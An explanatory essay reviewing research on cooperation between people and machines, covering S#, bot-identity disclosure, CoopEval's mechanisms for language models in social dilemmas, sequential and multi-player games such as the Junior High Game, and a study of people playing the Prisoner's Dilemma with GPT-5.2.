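Crandall's group emphasized S#'s honesty about its plans, but their experiments did not tell participants that it was a machine. Dafoe and colleagues raise the general question of what norms machines should follow when they communicate, "such as perhaps declaring their (machine) identity", but do not settle it.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), again with Crandall, tested the possible downsides of such a norm in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Comparing the four combinations separates the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of what participants were told.

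Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants were told their partner was a bot. Participants who thought they were playing a bot remained biased against it even as they gained experience with its cooperative behaviour.

This is awkward for both positions. It suggests that a machine may succeed with people partly because they don't know what it is, and that requiring disclosure could leave some people worse off in the short run. That doesn't mean machines should stay hidden, because the study measured cooperation in one game, while much of the case for disclosure rests on people's right to know whom they are dealing with and on the trust that would be lost if they found out later. People's attitudes toward machines may also have changed since 2019, now that many of them talk to one every day.

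### Mechanisms for language models

The most direct recent test of the agenda's ideas about commitment and institutions is CoopEval. Tewolde and colleagues took six language models from 2024 and 2025, told each to maximize its own points and had them play one another in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. With nothing added to the games, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then tried four mechanisms:

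- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 and can see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but each player can see the partner's record. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose for them, and its rule is public. It might cooperate if everyone has delegated and defect otherwise.
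- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can remove the dilemma. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If a contract says every defector must transfer 2 to the other player, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

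The researchers proved that all four mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation among selfish players, though for reputation, the proof applies to the version with the fuller record. In practice, the results differed widely. In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after 1,000 steps of simulated evolution, in which models that earn more become more common.

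| Mechanism | Average across all pairings | After simulated evolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition, the mechanism behind all of Crandall's work, scored fairly well with no outside enforcement, and nearly perfectly once the weaker players had died out. Its initial score was lower partly because several models often defected in the first round of the harder games. A lack of incentive doesn't explain the difference, since cooperation in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma can be sustained whenever the chance of another round is at least 0.5, and the researchers used 0.8.

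Cooperation also depends heavily on the model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in repeated games, and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, much as theory would suggest for games with a known last round. From one model generation to the next, cooperation rates fell at OpenAI and rose at Google, so CoopEval's scores may not hold for newer models.

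Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk because, on its own, it can't make cooperation rational in a one-round dilemma. That is correct, but it means they tested repeated play only without letting the models exchange messages. Models could negotiate under two of the other mechanisms, where they drafted mediators or contracts and voted on them, and usually at least one proposal won everyone's approval. CoopEval did not test Crandall's combination of repeated play and non-binding messages, which might have helped with those bad first rounds.

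## Do results from small games carry over to richer settings?

In CoopEval, as in most tests of S#, a player cooperates by choosing a single move, which the researchers know in advance. Critics of matrix games object to this simplification because cooperation outside the laboratory is rarely a single choice identified in advance.

### What a payoff table leaves out

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues argued that real dilemmas are spread out over time. Two flatmates who share a kitchen, for example, each do hundreds of small things over months, and only the pattern shows whether they are cooperating. They can also cooperate a little or a lot, and doing it well takes some skill, whereas a player in a matrix game cooperates just by choosing "cooperate" over "defect".

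Their alternative, the sequential social dilemma, is a game of many moves through changing situations, together with two separate sets of policies (full rules for what to do in each situation), one counted as cooperative and the other as defecting. Researchers let the policies play each other and enter the long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. The game is a dilemma if mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even mix of exploiting and being exploited, but players still have a reason to defect. That reason can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator pays even more, or fear of being exploited.

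In Gathering, one of their two test games, players collect apples and can zap a rival out of the game for a while. In the other, Wolfpack, two hunters chase prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Learning agents with larger neural networks became more aggressive in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Aggression was the harder skill to learn in Gathering, and teamwork was harder in Wolfpack, a difference that a payoff table would not show.

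*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) repeats the criticism, and *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) calls sequential dilemmas "the most powerful framework today" for measuring cooperation realistically. The criticism is of matrix games as a method, not of Crandall in particular, and Leibo and colleagues made it eleven months before the S# paper appeared. Crandall and colleagues cite Leibo's paper as an example of machine learning that needs thousands of rounds to produce cooperation, if it produces any.

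### Crandall's reply and the limits he admits

Crandall's group started with small games partly because they can all be listed. Researchers can test an algorithm on all 144 structures, which prevents its designers from picking only the cases where it does well, but nobody has a comparable list of games like Gathering.

The list covers only the ranking of payoffs, but their size also matters. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. Payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 have the same ranking, but the threshold drops to (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

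The other part of the reply is that S# also works in repeated stochastic games such as the Block Game. Crandall's group calculated S#'s possible plans for a scenario in which two players share energy on a small power grid, and the range of compromises looked much like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This answers the complaint about time, since a plan in such a game is a whole course of action, but not the complaint about learning. S# calculates its plans from a full description of the game, whereas Leibo's agents had to learn how to cooperate by trial and error.

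Crandall and colleagues agree that cooperation comes in degrees. They write that mutual cooperation is "usually not an all or nothing event" and that they count it as one for simplicity. This objection is the least damaging because their main measure of success, total payoff, does vary by degrees.

Crandall and colleagues also admitted that people played S# in only five games, all with two players, perfect information and payoffs that stayed the same from round to round. The stock messages were another limit. They said the results gave them "some confidence" about other scenarios, and later work at BYU tested several of these limits.

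### Relationships that keep changing

Friends and colleagues rarely face the same problem twice. Crandall and Pham (2019), in *Cooperating in Long-term Relationships with Time-Varying Structure*, modeled this with "interaction games", in which the players' goals, available actions and payoffs change from one encounter to the next, often in ways they can't predict or control. A player using a trigger strategy will find it hard to work out how long to punish a defector when nobody knows what the next encounter will be worth.

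Crandall and Pham adapted several algorithms for repeated games and concluded that at least some of the methods carry over with modifications. In a 2020 master's thesis at BYU, *Towards Cooperating in Repeated Interactions Without Repeating Structure*, Pham then paired the adapted algorithms with people in two such games. The algorithms kept many of their familiar properties, but the added complexity seemed to change which kinds of behavior succeeded, especially when the players couldn't communicate.

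### Efficient plans that look risky

In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) found a more specific problem using the Block Dilemma, a version of the Block Game with two fair ways to cooperate. In "efficient cooperation", the players take turns getting the most valuable set. This gives the highest payoffs, but whoever gives up the good set first has to trust the other to return the favor. In "aloof cooperation", each player takes a decent set every round and leaves the other alone, which gives lower payoffs but carries little risk.

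Twenty pairs of people played 15 rounds for real money. Pairs who could talk freely often took turns and earned $1.08 per person per round. The ten pairs who couldn't communicate earned $0.67, and none of them settled into efficient cooperation. Pairs of S# players often reached efficient cooperation even without communicating, and they almost never chose aloof cooperation.

These habits clashed when people played with a silent S#. The researchers had S# control Tibor, a robot arm with a screen for a face, and 45 people played against it. When Tibor gave no signals, the players cooperated in only about 25% of rounds. The rate more than doubled when Tibor announced its plans, and also when it only showed emotions and followed people with its eyes. The second result is slightly at odds with the earlier finding that plans matter more than manners. With only about 11 people in each condition,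 the study is too small to show much about which kind of signal works better.

People might have disliked playing with a robot, so the researchers ran a further test in which ten participants played with a silent person who secretly followed S#'s instructions. Play broke down into fights again, and participants earned about half as much as people did with an ordinary human partner. The main problem was therefore S#'s strategy. Its aspiration level starts too high for aloof cooperation, the option that silent people prefer, so S# doesn't consider it until after several bad rounds.

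Matrix games had already shown that S# did poorly with people when it couldn't talk. The Block Dilemma helped explain why. The Prisoner's Dilemma could hardly have done so because it has only one obvious way to cooperate. The Block Dilemma also showed that S# bargains hard. When Tibor, which used S#, could state its plans, it proposed keeping the best set every time in 12 of 22 games, while people proposed this for themselves in four. Across all conditions, Tibor earned $0.90 a round and its partners earned $0.61.

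### More than two players

The most detailed case against two-player games as a test of social skill comes from Crandall's own group. In *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents*, Skaggs, Richards and colleagues (2024) point out that such games have conflicting interests but leave out much else about human societies, including how people form groups, how some become more powerful than others, and how relationships keep shifting.

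Their Junior High Game adds all of this. Each player tries to become popular, and in every round divides a supply of tokens between keeping them, giving them to others, and using them to attack others. In the published experiments, a kept token was worth 0.95 to its owner, a given token was worth 1.3 to the recipient, and an attack with no defense moved 1.6 from the victim to the attacker. The game multiplies these values by the popularity of whoever spends the token, so gifts from popular players help more and their attacks do more damage. Each round has a weight of only 0.2 against the accumulated past, so popularity changes gradually.

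This game still contains the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two equally popular players can only give to each other or keep. Each gets 1.3 if both give and 0.95 if both keep. If only one gives, the other gets 0.95 + 1.3 = 2.25 and the giver gets nothing. In the larger game, players must also choose whom to play this dilemma with and what to do about everyone else.

Whether a defense holds also depends on the number of attackers. The tokens a player keeps block an attack completely if they outweigh the attacking tokens, with each side's tokens weighted by popularity. A player with a popularity of 100 who keeps half their tokens has a defense of 50. An attacker with a popularity of 80 who spends half their tokens has a strength of 40 and gains nothing, but two such attackers have a combined strength of 80 and break through.

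In one game, seven experienced human players split into two groups that traded internally. A member of the smaller group attacked someone in the larger one, the victim's friends retaliated, and by round 17 the smaller group was powerless. Members of the larger group then fell out with one another. All seven players could have become very popular if they had given to one another equally throughout.

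### Agents that join groups but don't defend them

Skaggs and colleagues built an agent called CAB (for "community-aware behavior") to play this game. In each round, it works out from past exchanges who belongs to which group. It then picks a group to belong to, based on factors such as the group's strength, CAB's standing in it and how well the members repay each other. Finally, it decides how many tokens to keep for defense and whether to attack anyone, and gives the rest mainly to members who have reciprocated. Ninety parameters control these choices, and the researchers tuned them through 200 generations of simulated evolution.

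Twenty-four experienced volunteers then played three games each, in groups of eight that contained two, four or six CAB agents. They knew that about half of their opponents overall would be bots, but not which ones. The agents ended up nearly as popular as the people, with no statistically significant difference, though they did less well when people were in the majority. They got there differently:

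| | Kept | Given | Used to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.8% | 75.8% | 8.4% |
| CAB agents | 37.1% | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Groups with more CAB agents were more equal and more prosperous on average, because attacks reduce total popularity. But CAB agents also failed to help their friends. In one game, when a person attacked another player, a human friend of the victim struck back, but a CAB friend did nothing.

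The researchers tested how serious this weakness was by putting eight CAB agents in a game with two programs that coordinate to steal from everyone else.

| How the CAB agents got their parameters | Average popularity of CAB agents | Average popularity of conspirators |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved without conspirators | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved with conspirators | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Set by hand to avenge friends | 262.4 | 13.2 |
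| Set by hand, then evolved without conspirators | 9.4 | 144.9 |
| Set by hand, then evolved with conspirators | 19.6 | 125.1 |

Agents that evolved with conspirators survived by keeping all their tokens, which is safe but gives up all the gains from trade. The hand-set agents did far better, but their performance collapsed when they evolved further. Skaggs and colleagues explain that evolution rewarded each agent for its own success, which discouraged it from attacking anyone, even to defend a friend.

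This differs from two-player games, where S# gives up some payoff to punish a partner but also gets the benefit if the partner reforms. In a group, whoever punishes a bully gives up payoff for a benefit that everyone shares, so each member does better by leaving the punishment to others. The result also supports Leibo's point about learning, because a very effective cooperative policy was available and the learning process moved away from it.

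### A model of how people play

Skaggs and Crandall (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, turned from agents that play well to agents that play like people. They had records of 66 games with 5 to 12 players each, and set aside 15 all-human games for testing. They compared two models of how people decide, CAB and a version of tit-for-tat adapted to groups. They fitted each model once to average behavior and once to the whole spread of playing styles, using a pool of 100 parameter sets.

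The CAB model fitted to the spread of styles, called hCAB, came closest to the human games. Across 11 measures, such as inequality, reciprocity and how sharply players split into groups, its distance from the human games was 3.4 on a scale that accounts for correlations between the measures. The five alternatives ranged from 7.1 to 18.8. A statistical test could not distinguish hCAB groups from human ones (p = 0.486) but easily distinguished all the others. With only 15 human games for comparison, this does not show that the two are alike, and hCAB agents clearly changed their behavior less from round to round than people did.

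Tit-for-tat is the best-known account of cooperation between two players, but in groups its behavior swung from round to round in a way that looked nothing like human play. This suggests that people act partly on who belongs to which group.

Eight experienced players then took part in games with four people and four hCAB agents and tried to say which was which. They were right 56.7% of the time, against a chance level that Skaggs and Crandall put at 57.1%. That benchmark favors the model, because each player judged four bots and three people, and 57.1% is the score for calling everyone a bot. Picking four of the seven at random as bots would average only 51%, so the participants may have noticed a little, though clearly not much. People did play differently from the hCAB agents, spending 15% of their tokens on attacks compared with the agents' 5%.

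Skaggs and Crandall warn that larger groups or players from other cultures might behave differently, and that the value of the work depends on how well the game represents real human networks. Nobody has checked how well it represents these players' own networks. The study compares people's moves with an agent's moves in the same game, not with how those people treat their real friends and rivals.

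CAB and hCAB agents also only allocate tokens and don't send messages, so these studies don't test whether Crandall's main finding, that cheap talk wins people's cooperation, extends to groups.

### Free conversation with a language model

Language models have made the fixed menu of messages unnecessary. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas each. Every round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Most people played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and knew their partner was an AI chatbot. The rest played against another participant.

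| Partner and conversation | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no conversation | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, a chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, a chat before every round | 76% |

The jump from 49% to 84% is good evidence that Crandall's result didn't depend on stock phrases. It also shows that talk can work when people know they are dealing with a machine, which is encouraging after the 2019 finding that disclosure eliminated bots' advantage. The condition without conversation and the one with a human partner took place at a different university from the other two, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap. The smaller gap between human and AI partners is less certain, and it had mostly disappeared by the last three games.

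GPT-5.2 was also easier to cooperate with than S#. It opened with cooperation in at least about nine out of ten games, whether or not it could chat, while S# may begin by trying for a better deal. When cooperation broke down in games without conversation, the person had almost always defected first. Conversation therefore helped by changing how people acted toward a partner that was already willing to cooperate. The experiment doesn't show whether free conversation would help a machine that bargains harder.

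Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats is weak evidence about people, however, because it combines their messages with GPT-5.2's. In the games with a chat before every round, people sent only about 14 of the roughly 560 messages that contained a threat. Most of the threats that weren't carried out came from GPT-5.2.

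The game is still a two-player matrix game with fixed payoffs and perfect information. Cooperating meant choosing option A, so "let's both pick A" was a complete plan, which may be partly why further chats added almost nothing. In the Block Dilemma, people needed conversation to work out which plan was best and who should go first. In the Junior High Game, they would have to agree on whom to trust and who should make the sacrifices needed to stop a bully. A language model can discuss such things at length, but it had no reason to in this experiment.
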